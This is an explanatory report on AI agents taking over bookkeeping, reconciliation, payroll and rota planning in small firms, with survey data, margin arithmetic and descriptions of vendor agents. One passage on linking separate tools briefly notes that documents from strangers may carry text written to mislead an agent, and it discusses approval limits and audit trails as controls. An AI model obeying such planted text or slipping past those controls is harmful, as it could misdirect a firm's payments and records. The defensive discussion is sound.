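# AI automation of back-office work in small firms: effects on margins and the productivity evidence

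## What is back-office work in a small firm, and what does it cost?

Back-office work is the work a firm needs to keep running but does not sell to customers, such as bookkeeping, invoicing, payroll, scheduling and planning. A plumbing company sells pipe repairs, but it must also send bills, check that customers have paid, pay its staff, file tax returns and decide which plumber goes to which address. Economists count part of this work among transaction costs, which are the costs of finding, agreeing, checking and settling a deal, apart from the price of what is bought.

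Large firms usually run this work through enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which keeps orders, stock, accounts and staff records in one shared database. A small firm is more likely to have an accounting package, a spreadsheet, an email inbox and a folder of receipts, with a person copying information between them. Firms can now hand some of that copying to an AI agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, with some freedom to choose the steps. The value of this to a small firm depends first on how much the work costs it today, and researchers disagree on whether small firms carry a heavier burden than larger ones.

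Definitions of "small" differ. *Key Small Business Statistics 2025* (ISED, 2025), from Canada's industry department, defines a small business as one with 1 to 99 paid employees. By that definition, 98.2 percent of the country's 1.10 million employer businesses were small in December 2024. The count generally leaves out firms with no paid employees, such as a plumber who works alone. These firms have no office payroll for automation to cut, and the owner does all the paperwork unless an outside accountant takes it on.

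### A week in a ten-person plumbing company

A small plumbing firm might have an owner, seven plumbers, an apprentice and an office manager. On Monday the office manager sets the rota, then rebuilds it when a plumber calls in sick. Customers ring for quotes, and the owner prices the jobs in the evening. Plumbers come back with job sheets and receipts for parts. Somebody turns each sheet into an invoice and enters each receipt against the right job.

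Incoming payments carry reference numbers that may not match an invoice, so the office manager does a reconciliation, checking the firm's records against outside records such as bank statements. Payroll, including overtime and tax deductions, is done on Friday. Customers who have not paid need reminders. Each month the firm also does the month-end close, which means completing, checking and fixing the accounts. The owner then tries to work out whether there will be enough cash for the next tax bill.

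One office manager in a firm of ten is about typical for plumbing, heating and air-conditioning contractors. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,236,740 jobs at these contractors in May 2023, of which 150,410 (12.2 percent) were office and administrative jobs. These included 45,890 general office clerks, 24,620 bookkeeping clerks, 12,840 dispatchers and 2,340 payroll clerks. Office staff earned an average of $47,980 a year, compared with $66,850 across the trade, so their pay made up about 8.7 percent of all wages. That share had hardly changed since May 2018, when the same calculation from the bureau's figures gives 9.1 percent.

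These figures only roughly match back-office work. They include receptionists and customer service staff but exclude 8,350 accountants and auditors, as well as managers who do their own paperwork. They also cover firms of every size.

### Fixed costs and the size of the burden

Much back-office work is a fixed cost that does not shrink with the firm. Suppose a monthly payroll run takes two hours of preparation and filing, plus five minutes for each employee. A firm with two employees then spends 65 minutes per employee, a firm with ten spends 17, and a firm with a hundred spends about six. The same is true of single jobs, since an invoice for a new tap takes about as long to write as one for a new boiler. A large firm can also employ a payroll specialist who knows the rules by heart, while the owner of a small firm has to look them up each time.

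The clearest measurement of this pattern comes from Germany. *Sieben Prozent der Arbeitszeit im Mittelstand für bürokratische Prozesse* (Schwartz, 2025) uses a survey in which the state bank KfW asked 9,556 small and medium-sized firms to estimate how many working hours a month they needed to meet all their legal obligations.

| Firm size | Share of working time | Hours per month |
|---|---|---|
| Owner working alone | 8.7% | 11 |
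| Under 5 staff, including owners working alone | 7.7% | 18 |
| 5–9 staff | 5.3% | 55 |
| 10–49 staff | 3.7% | 90 |
| 50 staff or more | 3.0% | 310 |
| All firms | 6.9% | 32 |

For a firm of ten people, 3.7 percent of working time is about 55 hours a month. The median firm spent about 3 percent of its working time on these duties, but one firm in ten spent 15 percent or more. When Schwartz priced all the hours at average German labour costs, they came to 3.9 percent of these firms' total staff costs. The 6.9 percent average is much higher because it counts every firm equally, and most firms are tiny.

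Legal duties and back-office work only partly overlap. Firms most often named tax as a heavy burden (70 percent), followed by record-keeping (52 percent) and accounting (41 percent), which are all back-office work. But the survey question also covered fire safety and environmental rules, and it left out work that no law requires, such as quoting, chasing late payers and planning the rota.

American research suggests the opposite about firm size. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) marked 829 of 19,636 task descriptions from a US database of occupations as related to regulation. They used these to work out the share of each occupation's time spent on compliance (34.3 percent for a compliance officer, zero for many other jobs), then applied those shares to what each employer paid for each occupation. Between 2002 and 2014, the average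 firm spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill on compliance by their narrow definition, and 3.33 percent by a broad one that includes tax work.

The share was lowest in the smallest firms. It peaked at around 500 employees, 47 percent above the level in the smallest firms, and then fell. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to rules that exempt small businesses, and the fall to economies of scale, as large firms concentrate the work among specialists.

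The two results probably differ partly because they count different people's hours. The American method works from job titles, so a plumber who spends Friday afternoon on tax forms counts as a plumber. Trebbi and colleagues did check 14 million job advertisements and found that, within the same occupation, mid-sized firms asked for more compliance skills than small firms did. But owners do not advertise their own jobs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the wage survey behind the estimate also excludes the self-employed, owners and partners of unincorporated firms, and unpaid family workers.

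The American estimate also leaves out outside accountants, a gap that looks large for small firms. Schwartz found that outsiders did 34.6 percent of the compliance hours of German small and medium-sized firms. Trebbi and colleagues thought the gap was small, because industry surveys put outside advisers at 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing. The American figures are good evidence on what firms pay their own employees to do, and they show that exemptions protect small firms, but they are a poor guide to the total compliance load on a ten-person firm.

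Tax research supports the fixed-cost account. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that researchers at the Internal Revenue Service had compared the time and money businesses spend on tax compliance with their receipts, assets and number of employees. On all three measures, the results were consistent with small businesses facing large fixed costs, with each further unit of size adding less to the total. A German machine-builders' association, quoted by the news service idw, put the cost of bureaucracy at over 6 percent of turnover in a smaller firm and at 1.3 and 1.6 percent in two larger ones, but the association is a lobby group and its figures cover only a handful of cases.

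The absolute numbers are less reliable than the pattern. Most of them depend on people's memory of how long paperwork took, and the wording of a question can change the answer enormously. In 2020 the US tax authority, the IRS, introduced a redesigned survey and newer data, and its estimate of the time businesses spend on income tax fell by about 2.1 billion hours. The IRS is still revising its estimates. NTUF, a campaign group, had to update its compilation of them, *2026 Tax Complexity* (2026), within two weeks after the IRS significantly changed its figure for the tax return that employers file each quarter.

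Business Quarter's *Finance admin weighs on SME growth plans* (2026) reports survey figures from Monzo, a bank that offers business accounts. Small and medium-sized British firms told Monzo that they spend 53 minutes of every working day on financial administration, and 39 percent said they believe it holds back their growth. The time adds up to between 18 and 19 hours a month, close to the German figure for firms with under five staff, although the two surveys asked about different work. Monzo gains if owners feel the burden is heavy, so its figure is better treated as a rough check than as a measurement.

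### Margins, and the hours nobody pays for

Back-office costs matter to a firm's owner because they affect its profit margins, which can be gross, operating or net. Suppose the ten-person plumbing company takes in $1,500,000 a year and spends $840,000 on parts, subcontractors and plumbers' wages. The remaining $660,000 is gross profit, and the gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue, here 44 percent. The office manager, rent, vans, insurance and software cost another $510,000, which leaves an operating profit of $150,000. The operating margin is profit from ordinary business, before interest and tax, as a share of revenue, here 10 percent. Interest and tax take $40,000, which leaves a net profit of $110,000 and a net margin of 7.3 percent. Most back-office spending is subtracted after gross profit is calculated, so cutting it raises the operating margin but doesn't change the gross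 margin.

Real firms in the trade look broadly similar. In ISED's *Financial Performance Data* for 2024, 21,334 small plumbing, heating and air-conditioning contractors in Canada had an average gross margin of 44.5 percent and an average net profit of 11.2 percent of revenue. The listed expenses include interest (0.5 percent of revenue) but no income tax, so the operating margin was roughly 11.7 percent. For American contractors of all sizes, figures from the trade association MSCA (2023) imply an operating margin of about 9.3 percent.

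These accounts also allow a rough estimate of what the office costs in cash. Labour costs were 30.4 percent of the Canadian contractors' revenue. If office staff received 8.7 percent of that, as in the United States, their pay came to about 2.6 percent of revenue. Fees to accountants, lawyers and other professionals added 1.2 percent. The total is a little under 4 percent of revenue, or about a third of the average net profit. This estimate combines data from two countries and from firms of different sizes, so it indicates only the order of magnitude.

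Few firms have a margin close to the average. A quarter of the Canadian contractors had a net margin below 1.1 percent, and another quarter had one above 27.0 percent. The most profitable quarter were also the smallest, with average revenue of C$344,600. Labour took only 14.3 percent of their revenue, against 39.2 percent in the least profitable quarter. A likelier explanation than exceptional management is that many are owners who do the work themselves and pay themselves out of profit. ISED's *Frequently asked questions* confirm that the data combine tax returns from incorporated and unincorporated businesses. The owner of an unincorporated firm is paid from its profit, so its costs include no wage for the owner. The owner of an incorporated firm may draw a salary, but it need not reflect the hours worked.

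This makes the cost of the owner's time hard to measure. Say the owner of the ten-person company works 2,800 hours a year, takes no salary and spends 400 of those hours on paperwork in the evenings. The cost of that paperwork appears in the accounts as zero. At the average hourly wage of a bookkeeping clerk in the trade ($24.37, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics data), it would be about $9,700, and at that of a general manager ($59.90), about $24,000. All 2,800 hours at the manager's rate would come to $168,000, which is more than the firm's operating profit. Singh Cassidy (2026), the head of Xero, which sells accounting software to such owners, complained about the lack of data in *Why America’s entrepreneurship boom is only half the story*, writing that "we're flying blind on owner outcomes".

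Unpaid hours are also one reason productivity, profit and margin can move in different directions. Labour productivity here means value added per hour worked, where value added is revenue minus what the firm buys from other firms. Suppose the nine employees work 16,200 hours a year for $600,000 in wages, and new software at $2,400 a year removes the owner's 400 hours of paperwork. The owner could stop working in the evenings, or use the time to win and supervise $120,000 of extra jobs, on which parts and subcontractors cost $108,000.

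| | Before | Owner stops evening work | Owner takes on extra jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,620,000 |
| Hours worked, including the owner's | 19,000 | 18,600 | 19,000 |
| Value added per hour | $39.47 | $40.19 | $39.98 |
| Operating profit | $150,000 | $147,600 | $159,600 |
| Operating margin | 10.0% | 9.8% | 9.9% |

Productivity rises and the margin falls in both cases, but profit falls in the first and rises in the second. The owner who stops evening work may well be the happier of the two, but the only change in the firm's accounts is a new software bill, and its payroll records don't change. Official productivity statistics come closer to capturing the owner's work, since the US series in FRED's *Employment for Construction* includes unincorporated self-employed people and unpaid family workers. But that series counts jobs, so it doesn't change when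 an owner gets 400 hours back.

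## How can AI agents handle documents and transactions without ERP software?

ERP software spares large firms much of the copying between separate tools. A small firm can keep its existing tools and have an AI agent do the copying. The agent reads the documents that pass between the tools, such as a supplier's PDF or a plumber's job sheet, and enters the information in each one.

The language model does only part of this work. Ordinary software still does the arithmetic and applies fixed rules, and a person usually approves anything that sends money or messages out of the firm.

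### A supplier's invoice, from the inbox to the month-end close

Suppose the ten-person plumbing company orders two boilers at $1,400 each and six thermostats at $60 each from a wholesaler. The order comes to $3,160, plus 8 percent sales tax. Both boilers arrive but only five thermostats, and the plumber who signs for the delivery notes the shortage. Two days later the wholesaler emails an invoice for the full order, $3,412.80 with tax. A typical system would handle it like this:

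| Step | What goes in | What the model does | What fixed rules do | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Email with a PDF | Recognises an invoice among other mail | Store the original file | Photographs any paper invoices |
| Extraction | The PDF | Reads supplier, number, dates, lines, tax and total | Check that the lines and tax add up | Corrects unclear fields |
| Matching | Invoice, order, delivery note | Pairs lines that use different wording | Compare quantities and prices | Asks the wholesaler for a credit |
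| Choice of account | Invoice lines, past entries | Suggests an account and a job | Allow only accounts on the firm's list | Confirms unusual items |
| Posting | The coded invoice | Prepares the entry | Refuse a repeated invoice number | Usually nothing |
| Approval | The entry and its documents | Summarises the shortage | Send large bills to the owner | Approves the corrected amount |
| Payment | Amount, due date, bank details | Proposes a payment date | Stop the payment if bank details have changed | Releases the money |
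| Reconciliation | Bank statement, posted bills | Suggests matches for unclear lines | Match identical amounts and references | Settles what is left |
| Month-end close | The month's entries | Lists gaps and drafts a summary | Lock the finished month | Signs off, with the accountant |

Older invoice software converted the page into text and then looked for each figure in a set place, so a new supplier's layout could make it fail. A language model that reads images can find the total anywhere on the page and can tell the invoice date from the due date. It returns the data in named fields, which ordinary code can check. On this invoice, $2,800 for boilers, $360 for thermostats and $252.80 in tax must add up to $3,412.80. If the model misread the price of a boiler as $1,460, the check would fail. Checking the arithmetic can't detect a misread supplier name, so the software also needs to look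 the name up in the firm's list of suppliers.

Some documents, such as receipts, never reach the office. Intuit, which makes the QuickBooks accounting package, has an Accounting Agent that texts the cardholder straight after a purchase that needs a receipt and asks for an upload, according to *Deep dive into Intuit Accountant Suite and new changes to QuickBooks*, an Accounting Today article that Intuit sponsored.

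Accountants call the comparison of invoice, order and delivery note a three-way match. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a position paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, classes invoice reading as a simple entry point and the three-way match as a medium-complexity task. The order may list a "30 kW combi" where the invoice has only a part number. The model pairs the two lines, and a fixed rule then finds six thermostats on the invoice but five on the delivery note. The extra thermostat costs $64.80 with tax, so the company owes $3,348.00 once the wholesaler agrees to a credit. But if the plumber ordered by phone, there is no written order, and if the delivery note also stayed in the van, the agent has nothing to check the invoice against.

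The right account can also depend on facts that appear in none of the documents. A thermostat might be for a customer's boiler, for stock or for the company's own office. Based on past entries, the agent will probably assume it is for a customer's boiler, and only somebody who knows that the office needed it can correct the mistake. Booking an office repair as job materials would also lower the gross margin that the owner sees, although the operating margin would stay the same.

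Posting an invoice records that the company owes the money, and a bookkeeper can reverse a wrong entry. A payment is much harder to get back. In one common fraud, a thief sends an authentic-looking invoice with their own bank details on it. A rule should therefore compare the bank details with those on file, and a person should phone the supplier on a number the firm already had. Koch and Wellbrock list high-value payments without human approval among the unsuitable places to start with agents.

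After a payment, a firm has to check that its bank statement agrees with its books. Workday, which sells finance and personnel software mainly to larger organisations, shows how to divide this work between rules and AI. Its customers can write rules that pair bank lines with recorded items, treat a lump payment as a single transaction and add items that first appear on the statement, such as service charges. A separate AI feature then works on the lines that the rules could not match. According to Workday's *Concept* page on AI bank reconciliation, the models learn from the customer's past manual matches and give each suggestion a confidence level and an explanation. When the amount and reference are identical, rules are predictable and cost little to run, so there is little reason to use a language model.

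During the month-end close, a firm can catch what earlier steps missed. Anthropic's guide *Using Claude for your small business* describes a close that starts with a single written request to Claude, the company's AI model. Claude matches QuickBooks records to PayPal settlements by amount and date, and lists missing deposits and fees that differ. It then flags transactions without a category, likely duplicates and expenses without a receipt. After the owner explains each flag, Claude updates a reconciliation spreadsheet and writes a one-page summary for the accountant. The owner and accountant decide what to change in the books.

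### Confidence scores and exceptions

A confidence score is the software's estimate of how likely a reading, match or category is to be correct. The software acts alone when the score is above a threshold set by the firm or the software maker, and passes lower-scoring items, called exceptions, to a person.

According to Xero, its agent system, JAX, reconciles a bank transaction by itself only when it has high confidence in the match. Otherwise it suggests a match or category and leaves the bank line for the user to reconcile. The suggestions draw on the firm's own reconciliation history and on similar, anonymised transactions from other Xero customers. Xero also lists everything JAX has reconciled on one review page and lets the owner or adviser switch the automation off for individual bank accounts.

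The right threshold depends on the consequences of a mistake. Suppose checking an entry takes one minute, while finding and fixing a wrong entry later takes thirty. If *p* is the chance that the entry is correct, posting it without checking it leads to an expected 30 × (1 − *p*) minutes of later work. That is less than one minute only when *p* is above about 96.7 percent.

The same calculation gives a very different result for payments. At the $24.37 an hour that bookkeeping clerks in the trade earn, a one-minute check costs about 41 cents. If the company could not recover a wrong payment of $3,348, skipping the check would make sense only if fewer than about one payment in 8,000 went wrong. It can therefore make sense to let an agent post an invoice on its own but require approval before it pays.

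This arithmetic assumes that the person checking catches every error and that the scores are well calibrated, so that about 97 of every 100 entries scored at 97 percent are correct. A small firm can hardly test the calibration from its own records. With 150 transactions a month, a 3 percent error rate means four or five mistakes and a 1 percent rate means one or two, and chance could hide the difference in any one month.

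A high score is also only an estimate of whether the model read the document correctly, so a legible fraudulent invoice can receive one. Systems therefore need to flag exceptions for other reasons, such as a new supplier, a missing document or an amount above the owner's limit. The wholesaler's invoice is an exception even though the model read every digit correctly.

Exceptions take up more time than their number suggests. Suppose an office manager spends three minutes on each of 300 documents a month, or 15 hours in total. If an agent handles 90 percent of them and the remaining 30 take six minutes each because they are harder, the manager still has three hours of work. Automating 90 percent of the documents therefore saves 80 percent of the time, and approvals and spot checks reduce that saving further.

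### A customer's invoice, from the quote to the receipt

A sale follows similar steps, starting with the owner's notes from a site visit, perhaps as a photo or a voice message. The model turns them into lines for labour and parts, the accounting package fills in prices and tax from its stored list, and the owner approves the quote. The price is partly a commercial decision, because the owner may want to charge less to win a large customer or more in a busy week.

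After the job, the model compares the plumber's job sheet with the quote. If the sheet shows two more hours than the company quoted, a rule can flag the difference, but the owner has to decide whether the customer agreed to pay for extra work.

Owners can now do much of the remaining paperwork from a chat window. Intuit's *QuickBooks Expands Connector in Claude and Plugin in ChatGPT* describes functions that create and send estimates and invoices, set up recurring bills, produce payment links and send reminders on overdue invoices. Some of them require an Intuit payments account, and they work only in the United States. Payroll is less advanced. The new tools answer questions about payslips, time off and whether the firm is ready to run payroll, but running it is on Intuit's list of future features.

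Anthropic's payroll-planning workflow reads overdue invoices, ranks the customers by payment history and drafts a reminder for each, friendly for those who normally pay on time and firmer for repeat late payers. Claude sends the reminders only after the owner has read and approved them. Intuit's Payments Agent predicts late payment and creates invoices and reminders. According to Intuit's own figures, reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *Intuit Rolls Out AI Agents for QuickBooks*, it gets businesses paid an average of five days sooner.

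The amount a firm receives often differs from the amount it invoiced. If a customer pays a $1,200 bill by card and the payment company charges 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, the bank receives $1,164.90. The payment company may also combine several customers' payments into a single deposit. The software must match each deposit to the individual invoices, mark each invoice as paid in full and record the $35.10 difference as a fee. An agent that sends reminders before the latest payments are reconciled will chase customers who have already paid.

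### What ERP software supplies

In a firm with ERP software, the storekeeper and the accounts department use the same record. When the storekeeper enters a delivery of five thermostats, both the stock record and the amount that the accounts department expects to pay change, so nobody has to transfer the information from one system to another.

The software also enforces rules. It can block a payment that exceeds the value of the goods delivered, prevent changes to a month that the accountants have closed, and stop the employee who adds a new supplier from approving payments to it. An audit trail, a log that ordinary users cannot edit, records who entered, changed and approved each item. This helps accountants trace mistakes and makes fraud riskier for anyone inside the firm.

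Small firms mostly went without ERP software because of the fixed cost of setting it up. Somebody has to describe how the firm works, configure the software, clean up and move the old records, and train the staff. If that work cost $100,000, it would take two-thirds of the plumbing company's annual operating profit, or $10,000 per person in the firm. A company of a thousand people could spend ten times as much on its larger project and pay only $1,000 per person. Software makers have since moved ERP to monthly subscriptions, which spread out the licence fee, but the firm still has to set up the software.

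Large firms seem to have benefited from ERP software. *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* (Hitt, Wu and Zhou, 2002) studied companies that had bought licences for R/3, an ERP system from the German software maker SAP. These companies performed better than others on a wide range of financial measures, and investors valued them more highly. However, performance and productivity slowed shortly after installation, and the data ended too early to show the long-run effect. Companies already doing well can also more easily afford a large software project, so the comparison does not prove that ERP caused the better results, and it is even weaker evidence of what a firm of ten people would gain.

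### How an agent joins separate tools, and what goes missing

An agent reaches other software through connectors, which are small programs that use a tool's interface, or API, the fixed set of requests it accepts from other programs. When the owner asks which supplier bills are due, the model receives the question and a list of available actions, such as finding a bill or creating an invoice. It picks an action and fills in the details. The connector passes the request to the accounting package and returns the answer, which the model uses to choose the next step. This continues until the task is finished or a step needs approval.

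AI agents cope with variety better than earlier office automation, which, as Koch and Wellbrock note, ran pre-defined steps on fairly stable screens and systems. They can also work without a direct connection to a firm's software. Anthropic's *Small Business* page lists 37 connectors, including QuickBooks and Xero, and says most workflows will also run on an uploaded spreadsheet or bank statement.

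But the result is still a set of separate tools. The wholesaler may appear under its full legal name in the accounting package, a nickname in the owner's contacts and an abbreviation on the bank statement, and the agent has to infer that all three are the same business. An ERP database can update linked records so that either all of them change or none do. An agent working across separate tools may post a bill, then lose its connection and leave the purchase order open. If it tries again, it may post the bill twice.

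Rules are also weaker when they exist only as written instructions. A $500 limit in an ERP system blocks any larger payment, regardless of what anyone asks for. If the owner tells an agent to ask before spending more than $500, the limit holds only as long as the model follows the instruction. The agent also reads documents from strangers, and some may contain text written to mislead it. Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026), in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, warn that systems which combine untrusted inputs, freedom to act and privileged access can be insecure by design. The three work at SAP, which sells ERP software, but firms of any size can apply their remedy, which is to have ordinary code check the model's output, enforce the business rules and limit what the agent can do.

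A small firm does have the advantage of giving an agent fewer options to choose from. A plumbing company with an accounting package, a bank account and an inbox leaves far fewer ways for an agent to go wrong. In a simulation with 208 office scenarios, Dhanyamraju and colleagues found that their two systems did well when choosing among fewer than ten specialist agents and scored lower when choosing among 200. They suggest that the larger and more confusing choice may be part of the reason.

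Even without ERP software, a firm's accounting package keeps the ledger balanced, records changes and gives users different permissions. Owners can add limits at the connector between the AI agent and the package. For example, the bookkeeping company Pilot offers a connector that links ChatGPT to QuickBooks, and its *Connect ChatGPT or Codex* tells users to review whether each company's access is read-only or includes changes.

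Koch and Wellbrock describe three levels of autonomy that fit this approach. A "read-first" agent searches, compares and drafts but changes nothing. A "prepare-and-approve" agent sets up entries and emails for a person to confirm. A "standard-case" agent completes narrowly defined routine cases on its own and refers every deviation to a person. Koch and Wellbrock advise firms to move to the last level only after establishing stable measurements and controls. The advice is sensible, but it comes from a review of other work, and they have not tested it in companies.

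The audit trail is harder to rebuild. Koch and Wellbrock recommend giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, so that the log shows which actions were the agent's. They cite a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 68 percent of organisations could not clearly tell human activity from agent activity. Anthropic's small-business product instead takes on the permissions of the person using it. *Introducing Claude for Small Business* presents this as a protection, because employees can't use Claude to see files that are closed to them. It does little to restrict Claude when the user is an owner with access to everything.

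### Agents inside the accounting package

The simplest option is to use the agents that come with the accounting software. Intuit's Accounting Agent categorizes transactions, looks for anomalies, reconciles accounts and flags items that need approval, according to Accounting Today's *QuickBooks is launching new innovations*, another article that Intuit sponsored.

Xero has extended JAX several times this year. *Xero adds AI tools to JAX for small business finance* (Bacudo, 2026) reported new features in July for documents, compliance, bank reconciliation and cash flow. *Xerocon 2026* (Gaetano, 2026) described most of the August changes as aimed at "unbillable" work, the preparation that has to happen before an accountant can start.

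Automatic reconciliation is less established than the marketing might suggest. In August, Xero's *What's new in Auto Bank Reconciliation* (2026) still called the feature a beta (a trial version), although it had reconciled more than 100 million transactions. Bacudo puts Xero's customers at 5 million, which gives an average of about 20 transactions each. Many firms would get through that many in a week or two, so most customers had probably used the feature lightly or not at all. Nearly three in four customers told Xero that it saves them time, but that figure doesn't measure how many hours they save.

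Agents inside the accounting package work directly on the ledger, with its stored suppliers, permissions and correction tools, so the owner has little to set up. However, they can miss information kept outside the package. If the plumber reported the missing thermostat in a text message, an agent that sees only the invoice and the ledger has no reason to question the bill.

### General agents connected to the firm's accounts

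A general agent can search the inbox, the calendar and the accounting package in one task, so it is more likely to find the plumber's message. Claude for Small Business began with 15 ready-made workflows and now has 43, including one for paying bills. Each starts in what Anthropic calls approval mode, in which nothing "sends, posts, or pays" until the owner agrees. Once owners trust a workflow, they can let it run on a schedule.

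OpenAI's equivalent is the dot, an assistant that keeps working between conversations. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that each dot has its own computer and uses the apps its owner connects. It also says that the owner chooses what the dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts. Dots became available worldwide on December 2, 2026, on the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan and the standard and premium Business plans, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

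Dots are less specialised than the accounting agents. The help page's examples are presentations, social media posts and app development, so a plumbing company would have to define its own invoice routine and decide which cases count as exceptions. OpenAI offers small firms a selection of finance plugins and controls over what each member of staff can use. Its page for small businesses quotes a demolition contractor who says a dot has reduced the time spent pricing jobs, which is encouraging, but the page is an advertisement.

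Payment is still the most restricted step. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a way for dots to buy things by card without seeing the card number, initially for US subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and total and approves each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan, which also records what the agent was allowed to buy. That would suit an online order for a replacement thermostat better than a wholesaler's invoice payable by bank transfer. Some websites and fraud systems may also block agents, and Constantin names the financial firms Schwab and JPMorgan among those that do.

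The boundary between AI agents and accounting software is becoming less clear. QuickBooks already works inside Claude and ChatGPT, and *Xero is betting big on AI to fix cash flow headaches* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Xero is bringing its customers' live financial data to both, and to Microsoft 365. A firm can keep its accounting package as the official record and use a general agent for related work.

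Someone still has to connect the tools, write the rules and test them on real invoices. This is a fixed cost similar to the one that kept ERP out of small firms, though far smaller. OpenAI has begun to pay part of it by funding and equipping local partners who, according to its *OpenWorks* page, offer small American businesses free, hands-on help with projects the owners choose.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Launches OpenWorks, Paying Local AI Experts Up to $8,000 a Month*, reports that the programme started on November 23 in 20 cities and that partners commit to four full days of in-person work a month, among other duties. The businesses get three free months of ChatGPT Business. At the highest stipend, OpenAI pays up to $2,000 per day of in-person help, which suggests that setting up an agent could cost some firms more than the subscription. The programme is too new to have results, and OpenAI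 was still recruiting its first partners when it published the page.

### Outside bookkeepers who use AI

An owner can also outsource the work to a company that uses AI agents. Collective, an American company, handles bookkeeping, payroll and taxes for people who run a business alone. PYMNTS's *Collective’s AI Back Office Gives Solo Business Owners Time Back* (2026) reports that AI is increasing how much bookkeeping Collective can handle and changing how quickly it needs to hire. Traditional accounting practices can buy similar tools. O'Bannon (2026), in *Financial Cents Launches AI Agents to Eliminate Accounting Busywork*, describes agents that work within a practice's existing routines, where each practice decides how much the agents do on their own.

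A bookkeeper restores some of the controls that ERP software enforces, because a second person sees the transactions and different people can record and approve a payment. Bookkeepers also see the same unusual cases at many clients. But they know less about the firm than its owner does, and would still have to ask what happened to the sixth thermostat.

When an agent saves an outside bookkeeper two hours on the plumbing company's accounts, the company's costs fall only if the bookkeeper charges less or takes over work that the office manager used to do. This matters for many small firms, since outsiders already do about a third of the compliance hours in Schwartz's German survey.

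## What can AI change in scheduling and planning?

A rota, a stock order or a cash plan depends on a guess about the future, whereas an invoice records a past transaction. Planning usually takes four steps: a firm forecasts demand, works out the staff hours, stock or cash it will need, chooses a plan that meets that need within its limits, and revises the plan when something changes.

Suppose the ten-person plumbing company expects four emergency calls on a Saturday. If each takes an hour and a half including driving, one plumber can handle all six hours of work in an eight-hour shift. Seven calls would take ten and a half hours and need two plumbers. Forecasting errors carry through to every later step, so even software that schedules perfectly for four calls can leave the company short a plumber if seven come in.

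### A weekend rota for three plumbers

Staff scheduling has a standard mathematical form. Let *x*(*i*, *s*) equal 1 if plumber *i* works shift *s*, and 0 if not.

| Part of the problem | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Minimise the sum of *c*(*i*, *s*) × *x*(*i*, *s*) | Keep total pay as low as possible |
| Coverage | For each shift, the sum of *x*(*i*, *s*) over all plumbers ≥ *d*(*s*) | Put enough plumbers on every shift |
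| Availability | *x*(*i*, *s*) ≤ *a*(*i*, *s*) | *a* is 0 if the plumber is away, otherwise 1 |
| Hours limit | For each plumber, the sum of *h*(*s*) × *x*(*i*, *s*) over all shifts ≤ *H*(*i*) | Keep everyone within their weekly hours |
| Rest | *x*(*i*, *s*) + *x*(*i*, *t*) ≤ 1 | Nobody works shifts *s* and *t* if they are too close together |

Suppose the company needs one plumber for each of three eight-hour shifts. The Friday shift ends at 10 p.m., and the Saturday and Sunday shifts start at 8 a.m. Local law requires 11 hours of rest, so nobody can work both Friday and Saturday.

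| Plumber | Pay per shift | Available | Hours left this week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $240 | All three shifts | 16 |
| Ben | $280 | Friday only | 16 |
| Cal | $360 | All three shifts | 8 |

Twelve rotas fit everyone's availability. The rest rule eliminates four of them and the limit on Cal's hours eliminates three more, which leaves five. An owner who fills the shifts in order, choosing the cheapest person each time, would put Ana on Friday. Cal would then have to work Saturday, Ana would work Sunday, and the weekend would cost $840. The cheapest rota puts Ben on Friday and Ana on Saturday and Sunday, and costs $760.

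Seven plumbers can cover 21 one-person shifts in about 560 quadrillion ways. A solver, software that searches for the best plan under fixed constraints, doesn't have to list them all. Once it has found the $760 rota, it can discard any rota that starts with Ben on Friday and Cal on Saturday, because those two shifts cost $640 and even the cheapest Sunday would bring the total to $880.

An experienced owner would probably find the $760 rota without help. A solver has more room to cut wage costs when there are more people and shifts, so in a very small firm the main gain is likely to be the time the owner saves on planning the rota.

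If Ana falls ill on Saturday morning, Cal can cover only one of the two remaining days. A solver can establish that no rota then meets every constraint, but the owner still has to decide whether to hire a subcontractor, ask Ben to give up his Sunday or turn away emergency calls.

### Stock and cash

Ordering stock for uncertain demand means weighing the cost of running short against the cost of leftovers. The standard rule for a single order, known as the newsvendor rule, is to order the smallest quantity *q* for which

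P(demand ≤ *q*) ≥ *C*ₛ / (*C*ₛ + *C*ₗ),

where *C*ₛ is the cost of being one item short and *C*ₗ is the cost of having one left over.

Suppose the plumbing company stocks portable heaters each winter for customers whose boilers fail. It loses $90 in profit on each missed sale and $30 on each leftover heater, which the wholesaler buys back at a discount.

| Heaters wanted | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
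|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Chance of this many or fewer | 10% | 30% | 60% | 80% | 95% | 100% |

The ratio is 90 / (90 + 30), or 75 percent, so the company should order five heaters, although average demand is 4.25. The fifth heater has a 40 percent chance of selling, so its expected gain is $36 against an expected loss of $18. A sixth would have an expected gain of $18 and an expected loss of $24. If the two costs were swapped, the company should order three.

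A forecasting model can improve the probabilities in the table, but even a perfect forecast could save the company no more than an average of $52.50 a winter on this item, which is what shortages and leftovers cost with five heaters in stock. A grocer with hundreds of perishable products has much more to gain.

Cash planning also needs a range of outcomes. Suppose a company has $40,000 in the bank and must pay $24,000 in wages and $35,000 in tax this month. A customer who owes it $30,000 has a 20 percent chance of paying late. The company will end the month with $11,000 if the customer pays on time and will be $19,000 short if the customer pays late. The probability-weighted average is a $5,000 surplus, which hides the risk that the company can't pay its staff.

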